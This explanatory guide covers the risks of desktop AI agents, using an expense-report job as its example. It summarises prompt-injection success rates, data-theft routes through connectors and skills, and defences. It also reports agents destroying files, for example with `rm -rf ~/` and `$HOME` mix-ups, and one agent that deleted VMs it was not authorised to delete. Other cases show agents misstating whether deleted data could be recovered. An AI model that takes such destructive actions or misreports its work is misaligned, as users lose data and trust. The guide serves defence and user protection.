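| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Not given | 20.8% |

In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had become its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

An attacker who made 15 attempts against Opus 5 was ten times as likely to succeed as one who made a single attempt. If every attempt independently had the same chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or 3.0% for 15 attempts at 0.2%. The measured figure is a little lower, probably because the model resists every attempt in some situations and is much weaker in others. The gap is larger in older results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success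 rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, while the formula gives 99% for 100.

Attackers can also try the same attack on many people. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who sends the same malicious receipt to 10,000 users of an agent can expect about 20 thefts, if every agent reads the receipt and has the access needed to steal something. These rates apply only when an agent reads hostile text, and most receipts contain none, so the risk for an ordinary expense report is lower.

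#### Why one model gets very different scores

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how the agent works. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. But in a public challenge described by Willison (2026), 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email assistant that ran on the same model and had written rules against obeying emails.

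The success rate of attacks on browser agents has fallen quickly. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

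Tests that use only known attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks through connectors. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers beat the same model within 15 attempts 20% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat but higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which are the kind a desktop agent mostly faces.

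Human testers can miss weaknesses too. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find successful attacks and tried it on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, which was prompted to act as the attacker, also attacked a Codex agent in ten data-theft tasks, and GPT-Red got the agent to send out sensitive data in more of them (The Hacker News, 2026).

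### How well the defences work

#### Training and content screening

Developers train models on examples of prompt injection so that the models learn to refuse the hidden instructions. OpenAI used GPT-Red for this training. According to The Hacker News, one kind of attack that GPT-Red found, which imitates the target model's reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

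Content screening separately checks the files and web pages an agent reads for hostile instructions. Its benefit depends on the quality of the screen. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an attacker that adapted its methods over 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

Experts disagree about how far this progress can go. In December 2025, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist (Nolan, 2025). Seven months later, The Decoder suggested in a headline that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers. Willison agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't recommend using an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build a provable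 defence on a probabilistic model.

Users also can't see training or screening happen, so they can do little about either beyond choosing a more resistant model and keeping the software up to date. Anthropic advises them to watch for suspicious actions too. PromptArmor, quoting Willison, thinks it's unfair to expect this of people who aren't programmers, and the hidden Teams message supports that view.

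#### Network allowlists

A network allowlist is a list of internet addresses that an agent's commands may contact, and the sandbox blocks all others. This stops the simplest kind of theft, in which the agent uploads a file to the attacker's own website.

The list of allowed services didn't stop the January attack on Cowork, because the attacker had an account with one of them. The virtual machine checked which service would receive the file but not whose account. Allowing any service that accepts uploads from the public, including email and online storage, creates the same weakness. A stricter filter could allow uploads only to the user's own account, but it would have to inspect the contents of each request as well as its address.

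An allowlist also restricts only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic warns that Cowork's network settings don't apply to web search, web fetch (the tool that opens web pages) or MCP connectors, including Claude in Chrome. Web fetch can open only search results and addresses the user has shared, so it is harder for an attacker to use. In the two image leaks, the data left through Teams and the Codex app's own window, not through a command in the sandbox. So for the expense report, the user should block network access for commands and turn off connectors, the browser and web search.

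#### Separate sessions for untrusted material

If a job really does need email or web access, the user can split it so that the session that reads strangers' files can't send anything:

1. Start a new session with only the receipts folder, and turn off every route to the internet. Ask for a table of dates, sellers, amounts and currencies.
2. Compare the table with the receipts and the card statement, and look for text that doesn't belong there.
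3. Start another new session with the email connector. Give it the checked table but not the receipts.

Hidden text in a receipt can affect the first session, but that session has no way to send a file out. The session with the email connector never reads the receipt, though an instruction could still reach it through the table's column for sellers' names. Dates and numbers are much safer, and the user can replace any odd-looking name with a short one.

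Separate sessions don't protect the user if both load the same malicious skill. Copilot Cowork, for example, loads skills automatically from a folder in the user's OneDrive. The user should avoid skills from unknown sources, because five malicious lines in an 81-line skill are easy to miss when skimming, and the expense report doesn't need a skill.

#### Designs that keep data from steering actions

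Researchers have also designed agents that choose their actions before they read anything untrusted. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two, CaMeL and FIDES, which first turn the user's request into a short program. Ordinary software can then check which steps the program takes and where its data goes.

For the expense report, the program might open each file in the receipts folder, have a model extract the date, seller and amount, and add them to a spreadsheet. The model can't call any tools. Hidden text in a receipt could make it extract a wrong amount, but couldn't make the program upload anything, because the program has no upload step. Unlike training, this protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

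The approach needs tools with a clear meaning, such as "read this file" or "send this email". It is much harder to apply to computer use, where the same mouse click might save a document or send it. It also works best when the agent can plan the job in advance, as it can with the Friday report. If the user asks it to "deal with whatever is in this folder", the agent has to read the files before it can plan, so any hostile text in them could influence the plan.

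## Preventing and recovering from accidental deletion

An agent can destroy files with no attacker involved. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* reviews nine cases from June 2025 to July 2026. The agent was usually doing a routine task, such as clearing a cache, and the damage often came from how the computer carried out its command. In three cases, a delete command covered far more than the task required. One wiped a Mac home folder, another a Windows drive, and the third all of a user's own files on a Linux system. Adversa AI and Docker, another main source for these cases, both sell security software for agents, so neither is neutral about how serious the problem is.

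### How a small cleanup becomes a large loss

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped their Mac while cleaning up an old project. Willison (2025) quotes the command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `rm` | Removes files without using the Trash |
| `-r` | Extends the removal to folders and everything inside them |
| `-f` | Turns off confirmation questions and ignores names that don't exist |
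| `tests/ patches/ plan/` | Names three folders in the project |
| The space before `~/` | Starts a fourth, separate target |
| `~/` | Stands for the user's home folder |

The first three targets matched the request. The shell, the program that interprets terminal commands, replaced the fourth, `~/`, with the full path of the home folder before `rm` started, so `rm` received an ordinary path. The space before `~/` mattered more than the slash after the tilde. Without the space, `plan/~/` would have meant a folder named `~` inside `plan`, because the shell expands a tilde only at the start of a word. Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* blames the slash, but `~` alone would have done the same damage.

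Nobody knows why the model added `~/`. The model may have found a folder in the project named `~`. Docker describes a case from the previous month in which Claude Code created such a folder by mistake. When it later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell expanded the tilde and the command deleted the real home folder. The command `rm -rf ./~` would have removed only the stray folder.

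An agent can also delete the wrong folder when it changes `$HOME`. This is an environment variable, a named value that the shell replaces with the path of the home folder. An agent may point `$HOME` to an empty temporary folder while it tests a program, then run `rm -rf "$HOME"` to delete that folder. If the change applied only to an earlier command, this deletes the real home folder instead. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described this kind of mix-up as the most common pattern in the deletions users had reported with GPT-5.6.

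Spaces in folder names can also make an agent delete the wrong folder. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete an old folder called `Receipts 2024`, and it runs `rm -rf /Users/ana/Documents/Receipts 2024`. The shell splits this path into two targets, `/Users/ana/Documents/Receipts` and `2024`. The command deletes the `Receipts` folder, which holds this year's receipts, and leaves the old folder in place. Putting the path in quotation marks prevents the split, but the shell doesn't expand a tilde inside quotation marks, which is one way an agent can end up creating a folder named `~`.

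On Windows, a lone backslash means the top of the current drive, so a backslash left over from a badly written quotation mark can make a command meant for one folder delete everything on the drive. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive* (2026) attributes one such loss to this kind of error. A stray backslash may also explain how Google's coding agent, Antigravity, erased a user's whole D: drive while trying to clear a cache at a path that began `D:\ETSY 2025\`. The agent had passed its command through two shells, one inside the other, and lost the inner quotation marks on the way. Adversa AI attributes the loss to unquoted spaces, but they can't be the full explanation, because a break at the first space would have left `D:\ETSY`. In a later Antigravity case, the command was `rmdir /s /q \`.

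### The main reported cases

| Date | Product and mode | Loss | Recovery | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Antigravity, Turbo | Everything on a D: drive | No photos, videos or other media | The user, on Reddit and YouTube |
| December 2025 | Claude Code, mode unknown | A Mac home folder, including saved passwords | None | The user, on Reddit |
| Early 2026 | Claude Cowork, mode unknown | 15 years of family photos | The photos, from iCloud | Nick Davidov, an investor |
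| 10 July 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultra | Most files in a Mac home folder | Not reported | Matt Shumer, an AI investor |

In the Antigravity case, a photographer with no background in software was using Turbo mode, which let the agent run commands without asking. Tom's Hardware's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire HDD without permission in catastrophic failure* reports that the recovery program Recuva couldn't restore any of the user's media files. Some readers doubted the story, but according to Adversa AI, the user sent Google the logs, and Google changed the product about twelve days later.

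The Mac user also lost the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Every app that relied on it lost its login, including Claude Code, which could no longer connect to Anthropic. It is unclear whether the user approved the command. Docker discusses the case alongside the setting that turns off Claude Code's approval prompts, but Adversa AI lists the approval mode as not stated.

In October 2025 another user, the developer Mike Wolak, reported that Claude Code had deleted every file he owned on a Linux system running inside Windows, even though he had permission prompts on. He had approved the command, but the permission check hadn't detected what it would expand to. Claude Code's log recorded the command's output but not the command itself, which made the failure harder to investigate.

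Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary Office files. It deleted a folder of between 15,000 and 27,000 photos. Docker credits the recovery to iCloud's 30-day retention of deleted files. Briefly's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* gives a slightly different account, in which the photos initially weren't in the trash or in iCloud, and Apple's support staff helped him restore an earlier iCloud backup. This case differs from the others because the command probably deleted the folder it named, but the agent had chosen the wrong folder.

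Shumer was using Ultra, a mode in which Codex works with little supervision. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Codex started a second agent to review its work, and that agent expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf` on Shumer's home folder. He stopped it partway through. This is the best supported of the four cases because OpenAI investigated the reports and confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files.

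#### The August 2026 report about Claude Opus 5

Several outlets reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had deleted a user's files during a backup, all relying on one Reddit post. The user wrote that the agent saved the backup in the wrong place, ran `rm -rf` to correct this, and then apologised for a typo. The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that follows Claude forums, called the account unverified and noted that much of the discussion treated it as a joke.

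The reports don't agree on how much the user lost. *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders!* (Rocky, 2026) describes the loss of a personal folder, The Daily Claude mentions the drive, and the headline of dev.ua's *Sorry, typo* refers to the developer's entire system. According to dev.ua, the user was running Windows with a Unix-style shell, which writes `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`, and the agent mistook the home folder for a temporary copy of the backup. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a log confirming it.

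### How often agents delete files by mistake

These cases show that such deletions are possible and which settings allowed some of them, but not how common they are, because nobody has counted the people who used the same agent in the same mode without losing anything. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI found "a handful" of cases and called them extremely rare. If a handful means five people, that is one in a million of Codex's five million weekly users. But if only 1% of those users had full access with no sandbox, it is one in 10,000 of the people exposed to the bug. The 1% is hypothetical, and the real figure could be very different.

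Reports of deleted files are also a biased sample. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, while someone with few followers might lose just as much and never make the news. People who restore their files from a backup have less reason to post.

Developers' own tests give rates of destructive behaviour, though for artificial tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the day before Shumer's loss, measures whether a model can finish a task without overwriting changes the testers planted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures destructive actions in simulated workplace apps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes a test of Claude models for destructive actions in production environments (the live systems a business runs on), according to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*.

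| Test | Failure rates |
|---|---|
| Overwriting a user's changes (OpenAI, July 2026) | GPT-5.5 12%, GPT-5.6 Sol 17% |
| Destructive action in workplace apps (OpenAI, September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol 2.9%, GPT-6 Astra 0.0% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 0.0% for both |
| Destructive action in production (Anthropic, April 2026) | Opus 4.5 25.0%, Opus 4.6 8.2%, Mythos Preview 0.8% |

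The testers designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so mistakes should be much rarer in normal use. In the overwriting test, GPT-5.6 Sol both finished the task and preserved the planted changes 44% of the time, the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

A model that scores 0.0% on this test can still delete files in settings the test doesn't cover. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.0% with OpenAI's default instructions, even though OpenAI had confirmed two months earlier that the same model was deleting people's files. The test used office and browser apps, while the deletions came from terminal commands.

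OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation and used a model to flag serious misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags, about one per 740 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received 34, about one per 1,600. The flags cover far more than deletion, including uploading private data and switching off monitoring. OpenAI also reports a case from real use inside the company, in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it cleaned up three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one.

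Newer models seem less destructive, but Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5, released after Mythos Preview, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. These results don't measure the chance that an agent will delete the receipts on a particular Friday.

### Why deleted files are hard to get back

When a person deletes a file in Finder or File Explorer, the computer normally moves it to the Trash or Recycle Bin, which is another folder. `rm` and `rmdir` skip that step and remove the file's entry from the file system. `rmdir` skips the Recycle Bin with or without `/q`, which only turns off the confirmation question. Antigravity's explanation to its user after the D: drive deletion, that the `/q` in its command had bypassed the Recycle Bin, was therefore wrong.

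A file's contents can remain on the disk after its directory entry is removed. On a traditional hard disk, they stay until something else overwrites them, so a recovery program may find them. On a solid-state drive, which nearly all new laptops use, the operating system sends the drive a command called TRIM, which lists the blocks that no longer hold files. The drive can then clear those blocks in advance to keep later writes fast. Docker reports that TRIM had already cleared the Mac user's files by the time the user tried to recover them.

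A synced folder isn't a backup either. Services such as iCloud and OneDrive keep the same files on every device, so they copy deletions as well as edits. Many of them do keep deleted files for a limited period, which helps. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes the loss of a C: drive to Antigravity on 21 July 2026. The user first called the loss irreversible but later recovered most of the files from the cloud. Davidov was also lucky with the timing. If the agent deletes a receipt in March and the user looks for it when filing taxes in June, a 30-day retention period will have expired. Late discovery is more likely when a job runs unattended.

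An agent's claim about whether deleted files can be recovered isn't reliable. Adversa AI reports that in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database and told its owner that the earlier version couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and the restore worked.

### How the protections would have performed

Three of the four main cases ended with a command that targeted a home folder or a whole drive. In the fourth, the agent deleted an ordinary folder that held valuable photos. Some protections work against only one of these two kinds of mistake.

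| Protection | Home folders and D: drive | Family photos |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before deletion | Only if the prompt showed the real target | Only if the prompt named the photos |
| Moving files to the trash | Probably, because the move would fail | Yes |
| Blocking dangerous commands | Yes, if the check sees the final path | Probably not |
| Snapshots | Yes, if one existed | Yes, if one existed |
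| Version control | Only projects with a copy elsewhere | No |
| Offline backup | Yes, up to the last backup | Yes, up to the last backup |

A confirmation prompt helps only if it shows what the command will actually delete. `rm -rf "$HOME"` looks harmless to someone who knows the agent has just made a temporary home folder, whereas "Delete 200,000 files in /Users/ana" makes the danger clear. *CRITICAL BUG* also reports that its author had got used to clicking approve after months without problems.

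Moving files to the trash instead of deleting them would have saved the photos. It would also have helped in the Mac cases, because a Mac keeps the user's Trash inside the home folder and a folder can't move into itself, so the command would probably have failed. But because the Trash is there, `rm -rf ~/` also destroys whatever is already in it. A user can ask the agent to move unwanted files to the trash, but the agent could still delete them unless the software enforces the instruction.

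Blocking `rm` doesn't prevent every deletion, because the file-search command `find` and short scripts can also delete files. According to 0dev's *Claude Downgrade Bug Deletes Developer's 700GB Home Directory*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home folder to a cleanup script that Claude had written. A filter also has to check the path after the shell has expanded it. Adversa AI found that some filters check only the original text, where the home folder can appear as just `~`. Even a perfect filter for home folders and drives would have allowed the photo deletion, because deleting one folder on a desktop is normal.

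A snapshot records the state of a disk at one moment. If a file is later deleted, the file system keeps its blocks for as long as the snapshot exists, so TRIM doesn't clear them. An ordinary delete command doesn't remove snapshots, but an agent asked to free up disk space might remove them another way. A snapshot is on the same disk as the files, so it doesn't help if the laptop fails or is stolen.

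In one of Adversa AI's cases, from December 2025, the coding agent Cursor deleted about 70 files in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop it from running anything. The developer could recover at least part of what was lost because version control was tracking the files. But version control stores its history in a hidden folder inside the project, so a command that deletes the home folder also deletes the history unless there is a copy elsewhere. Version control is also better suited to text than to a collection such as 15 years of photos.

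Offline backups that the agent couldn't reach would have limited all four losses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev lost a website's records and the snapshots meant to protect them. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes a coding agent that deleted a company's database and its backups with a single request in nine seconds. Backups on a drive that stays plugged into a laptop are similarly exposed to deletion.

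Narrowly limiting which folders the agent could access would have prevented the three larger losses, but not the photo loss if the agent could still access the whole desktop.

### What vendors promise

#### Anthropic

Cowork is supposed to ask before any permanent deletion. Anthropic says users must select "Allow" before Claude can perform "deletion tasks". That wording could mean that one approval covers a single file or everything the agent deletes afterwards. The difference matters in a case like Davidov's, where the user agreed to one kind of deletion and got another. Anthropic has changed Cowork considerably since then, so his experience doesn't prove that the current promise is false.

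To test whether approving one deletion also approves later ones, a user can ask Cowork to delete a worthless file, click Allow, and then ask it to delete a second worthless file. If no new prompt appears, the first approval covered both.

The promise has other gaps. It applies to Cowork, but the lost Mac home folder and Wolak's files involved Claude Code. It also doesn't mention overwriting. Adversa AI describes how Google's Gemini CLI tried to move files into a folder it had failed to create. Windows renamed each file to the missing folder's name, so each one overwrote the one before, leaving only one file. The agent never ran a delete command, so it would not have triggered a deletion prompt.

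#### Google

In December 2025, after the D: drive loss, Google added Secure Mode to Antigravity. According to Adversa AI, it stops commands from running automatically, confines the agent to its workspace and blocks access to the top level of drives. Seven months later, the forum post *CRITICAL BUG* reported the loss of a C: drive. The post attributes this to automatic execution in the default settings but also describes clicking approve repeatedly. Other forum users replied that Antigravity asks before each command unless someone has turned that off. Secure Mode may have been off or may have failed, so it is worth checking that it is on.

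#### OpenAI

OpenAI accepted that GPT-5.6 shouldn't delete a home folder even when the user has turned off every safeguard. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux's plans to change the model's instructions, steer users towards safer modes and add protections to the agent software. By 20 August, Codex was verifying the target of each deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). This check directly addresses the `$HOME` mistake without relying on the model to be careful. It would probably help less when the agent meant to delete a folder but shouldn't have.

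### How much work a backup can lose

A backup restores files as they were when it last copied them. If backups start every *T* hours and each takes *d* hours to finish, a user can lose up to *T* + *d* hours of work. This happens when a file changes just after one backup copies it and is deleted just before the next backup reaches it.

| Schedule | Time each backup takes | Most work lost |
|---|---|---|
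| Hourly | 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Daily | 1 hour | 25 hours |

These limits apply only if the backups run. If the backup drive stays at home while the laptop is away from Monday morning to Friday evening, the whole week's work can be lost.

The limits also depend on the user noticing a loss quickly. Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program, normally keeps hourly backups for 24 hours, daily ones for a month and weekly ones after that. If the agent creates a report at 10:00 and overwrites it at 15:00, the hourly backups hold the first version. Two days later, Time Machine may have kept only one backup from that day, and that backup may not include the first version.

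An unplugged drive can't receive hourly backups. The simplest compromise is to leave one drive connected for those and keep a second unplugged except during occasional full backups. Someone with only one drive can run a backup and unplug the drive just before starting the agent.

### A procedure for the receipts

The user should do all of this personally, without the agent, up to the fifth step.

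1. Copy the receipts into the `Expense job` folder, as before, and check that it holds 140 files.
2. Connect the backup drive and start a backup. On a Mac, choose Back Up Now from the Time Machine menu. On Windows, choose "Run now" in File History, which covers Documents but may skip a new folder elsewhere.
3. Try a restore. Pick one original receipt, restore it from the backup to the desktop, and open it to check that the amount is readable. If the receipt is missing from the backup, it may exist only in the cloud, so download it and run the backup again. Then eject the drive and unplug it.
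4. Take a snapshot. On a Mac with Time Machine set up, run `tmutil localsnapshot` in Terminal. Windows has nothing as simple for personal files, so make a second copy of the folder somewhere the agent can't open.
5. Connect only `Expense job` and ask for the report. Tell the agent to move anything it considers unnecessary into a subfolder called `To delete`, and to delete nothing itself.
6. Count the files afterwards. There should be 140 receipts and one report, including anything in `To delete`. Open the report, move it to Documents, and then delete the leftovers by hand.

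The restore takes a few minutes and needs repeating only every few months or when the user changes backup drives. The copies, the backup and the count are worth doing every Friday. If the agent then deletes everything it can reach, the user loses a set of copies and one unfinished report.

#### If files disappear anyway

The first sign of an accidental deletion may be repeated "Permission denied" messages during a small cleanup, which mean that the command has reached files the user doesn't own. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student describes asking Codex in March 2026 to delete unneeded files from a project, and realising only from these errors that it was working through the C: drive. The student lost about 700 GB.

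The user should stop the agent at once, since Shumer's quick reaction probably saved some of his files. The user should then disconnect the computer from the internet, so that it sends no further deletions to the cloud, and look for the files on the sync service's website from another device. Next, the user should check snapshots and backups. Recovery software is the last resort and should run from a separate drive, because installing it on the affected drive can overwrite the deleted files.

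## What keeps running when the laptop is closed, and how to stop it

Closing a laptop can pause a desktop agent, end its session or make no difference, depending on where the agent software runs. An agent can use local files all night only if a computer stays on.

| | Local session, laptop asleep | Computer kept awake, or a second machine | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| What continues | Nothing until the laptop wakes | Everything | Work on the provider's servers |
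| Files it can reach | None during sleep | Everything in the agent's scope, at any hour | Uploaded files and connected services, plus local folders while the computer is awake and the app is open |
| Where data is processed | On the computer, though text the model reads usually goes to the provider | The same | On the provider's servers, including copies of local files |
| What stops it | Sleep pauses or ends it, and shutdown ends it | Ending the session or shutting down the machine | Ending the session in the user's account |

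### What sleep does to a local session

A sleeping laptop keeps programs in memory but stops running them. When it wakes, they continue where they left off, but the agent's connection to the model has often timed out by then.

Claude Code can run sessions in the background under a program called the supervisor. According to Anthropic, these sessions survive sleep and resume when the computer wakes. A session that was in the middle of a response may come back frozen, and the supervisor restarts it when the user opens it. Shutting down the computer stops the sessions until the user opens or replies to them.

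Other local sessions end more easily. Anthropic warns that an older local Cowork session may have ended if the computer slept or the app closed. The Decoder's *Claude Code sessions now accessible from any device* reported in early 2026 that a local Claude Code session controlled from a phone reconnected after a network failure but ended after roughly ten minutes offline.

Closing the lid is therefore a poor way to stop an agent that is doing damage. A background session that was deleting files could resume when the user reopens the laptop.

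Scheduled tasks can also start when the laptop wakes. In the coding side of the Claude desktop app, a local task runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. If the laptop sleeps through the scheduled time, the app skips that run. When the laptop wakes, the app checks the previous seven days and starts one catch-up run for the most recent time it missed. Anthropic's example is a task due at 9 a.m. that runs at 11 p.m. A task scheduled to prepare an expense report on Friday could run on Monday morning and include weekend receipts that belong in the next report. The request should therefore give exact dates instead of "this week".

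### Keeping a computer awake

A Mac can go to sleep when it is idle or when its lid is closed. Most "keep awake" settings prevent only idle sleep. Closing the lid still puts the laptop to sleep when the Claude desktop app's "Keep computer awake" switch is on. According to *Closing the Lid Shouldn't Break the Agent* (claudenews, 2026), the same is true of `caffeinate -i`, the macOS command that Claude Code uses to keep the Mac awake.

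A MacBook normally stays awake with its lid shut if it is connected to power, an external display, a keyboard and a mouse. On many Windows laptops, the user can set the action for closing the lid to "Do nothing" in the power settings. On a Mac without a display, `sudo pmset -a disablesleep 1` turns sleep off completely until the user runs the command again with 0 instead of 1. claudenews points out that people may forget to turn sleep back on and put a running laptop in a bag, where it can overheat. Leaving the laptop open and plugged in with the screen locked is simpler, since locking the screen doesn't stop the agent's work on files.

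Some people run the agent on a second machine instead. Perplexity's Personal Computer can run around the clock on a Mac mini, and Clubic's *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* describes OpenClaw as suited to a mini PC that stays online all day. A second machine can hold only the files the agent needs, which protects the user's main computer. That protection is lost if the user syncs all of Documents to both machines through the same cloud drive.

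#### Background services

OpenClaw's gateway, which directs the agent, can run as a background service. Closing a terminal window usually stops a program started in it, but a service keeps running and can also start with the computer. RoboRhythms' *How to Run OpenClaw Agents as Persistent Background Processes* explains how to set this up with pm2 on a Mac or Linux and nssm on Windows. Both tools restart the gateway if it crashes, but they can't keep it running while the laptop is asleep.

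RoboRhythms promotes a paid hosting service as the easier option. Its claim that OpenClaw has no background mode of its own is doubtful, because OpenClaw's setup can install the gateway as a service. But it usefully warns that after a crash, pm2 restarts the gateway within seconds but doesn't resume the unfinished job. If the agent was moving each receipt to a "done" folder, a second run would report on only the remaining receipts. An unattended job should leave its input files where they are so it can safely start again.

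Automatic restarts also make a service harder to stop. If the user ends the gateway's process in Activity Monitor, pm2 may start it again. Claude Code's supervisor restarts most background sessions that exit unexpectedly, and these sessions keep running when the user closes the terminal.

#### Controlling a computer from a phone

Anthropic's Dispatch feature, from March 2026, lets a user send tasks from a phone to Claude on a desktop computer. The computer has to stay awake with the app open, and the setup screen includes a switch to keep it awake. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that a mistaken or manipulated instruction from the phone could lead to actions on the computer that are hard to undo. It advises users not to turn Dispatch on until they know how to disconnect quickly. Dispatch is no longer open to new users, and Anthropic directs them to cloud sessions.

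### How Cowork moved to the cloud

Cowork began in January 2026 as a local agent that ran commands in a virtual machine on the user's Mac. It added scheduled tasks on 25 February, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). At first these tasks ran only while the app was open, and missed tasks ran when the user returned, according to Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app*.

On 7 July, Anthropic began offering cloud sessions, along with Cowork for phones and the web, starting with Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* said users could close the laptop and go to a meeting while Claude kept working. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic explained that people disliked the local virtual machine's use of disk space and battery power, its effect on performance, and the fact that closing the laptop stopped the work (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix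 Rieseberg*).

On 6 October, Anthropic stopped letting individual subscribers choose between local and cloud sessions. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans now run in the cloud and that users can't switch back. Tasks already started on a computer stay there until they finish, and a banner marks them as local. Team and Enterprise customers can still choose, according to Clubic.

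Anthropic's help pages are inconsistent about where older scheduled tasks run. Its pages on scheduling and on the October change state that these tasks move to the cloud automatically, but its architecture overview still lists them as local. Someone with an old schedule can open its settings to see where it runs.

Clubic also points out that the Claude model always ran on Anthropic's servers, not on the laptop, and already received the text of any file it read. The change moved the agent's loop and its commands to those servers, so Anthropic now also receives a copy of each local file a task opens. In *Cowork nur noch in der Cloud*, Cornelißen (2026) considers this most important for people who connect folders of customer or staff records.

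Anthropic recommends Claude Code in the desktop app for new tasks that run only on the computer. To continue an old Cowork task there, a user can download its data, open it in Claude Code and run `/port-task-data`. But Claude Code's local command sandbox is off by default, so someone who switches for privacy should turn it on and check the folder limits again.

### How a cloud session reaches files on the laptop

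A cloud session gets copies of files in connected folders through the desktop app. This works only while the laptop is awake and the app is open and online. The user must also have started the session on the desktop or set it up as a scheduled task. A session started on a phone can't read the laptop's folders, even if the app is open on the laptop.

If the user closes the lid when the agent has read 90 of the 140 receipts, the session keeps running and can work on those 90, but it can't open the other 50 or save a report in the folder. The agent might wait, or it might finish a report that looks complete but is missing 50 receipts. The user should therefore ask the agent to put the number of receipts included at the top of the report.

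When the laptop wakes and the app reconnects, the session can reach the connected folders again under the permissions the user set earlier. Clubic describes the loss of access as temporary. Anthropic doesn't explain in its help pages whether a session automatically retries a file request that failed while the app was disconnected, so the user may have to tell it to continue.

A simple test shows what happens in practice:

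1. Start a session on the desktop and ask it to list the files in a folder that holds only a test file.
2. Close the lid, wait a few minutes, and ask for a new list from a phone. This should fail.
3. Open the lid, let the app reconnect and ask again. If the list appears without a prompt, the old permission is still active.

#### Scheduled tasks that use a local folder

Choosing a local folder for a scheduled task in Cowork turns on a setting called Require this computer, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. The task then runs only while the computer is awake and the app is open. A task without a local folder can run even when every device is switched off.

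Cupareanu (2026), in the newsletter *AI blew my mind*, found the same limit two days after the July launch. In her tests, a scheduled task that needed files from her computer never started while the computer was asleep. A morning summary of Gmail and a calendar works with the lid closed because it uses connectors. So the expense report won't run on a closed laptop if the user schedules it for Friday night and selects the Receipts folder.

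### Other products and Claude Duet

Other companies also combine cloud work with access to the user's computer:

| Product | With the laptop closed | How it gets the user's files |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT desktop app (OpenAI) | Local work stops during sleep | From the computer's disk |
| Gemini Spark (Google) | Its cloud computer can continue | From folders linked in the Mac app, and online services |
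| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft) | Work in Microsoft 365 can continue | From OneDrive and SharePoint, including synced folders |
| Personal Computer (Perplexity) | Its cloud work can continue, while local work needs a Mac that stays on | From connected folders on that Mac |
| OpenClaw | Stops if its gateway is on the laptop | From the machine that runs the gateway |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Continues on its own cloud computer | From connected apps |

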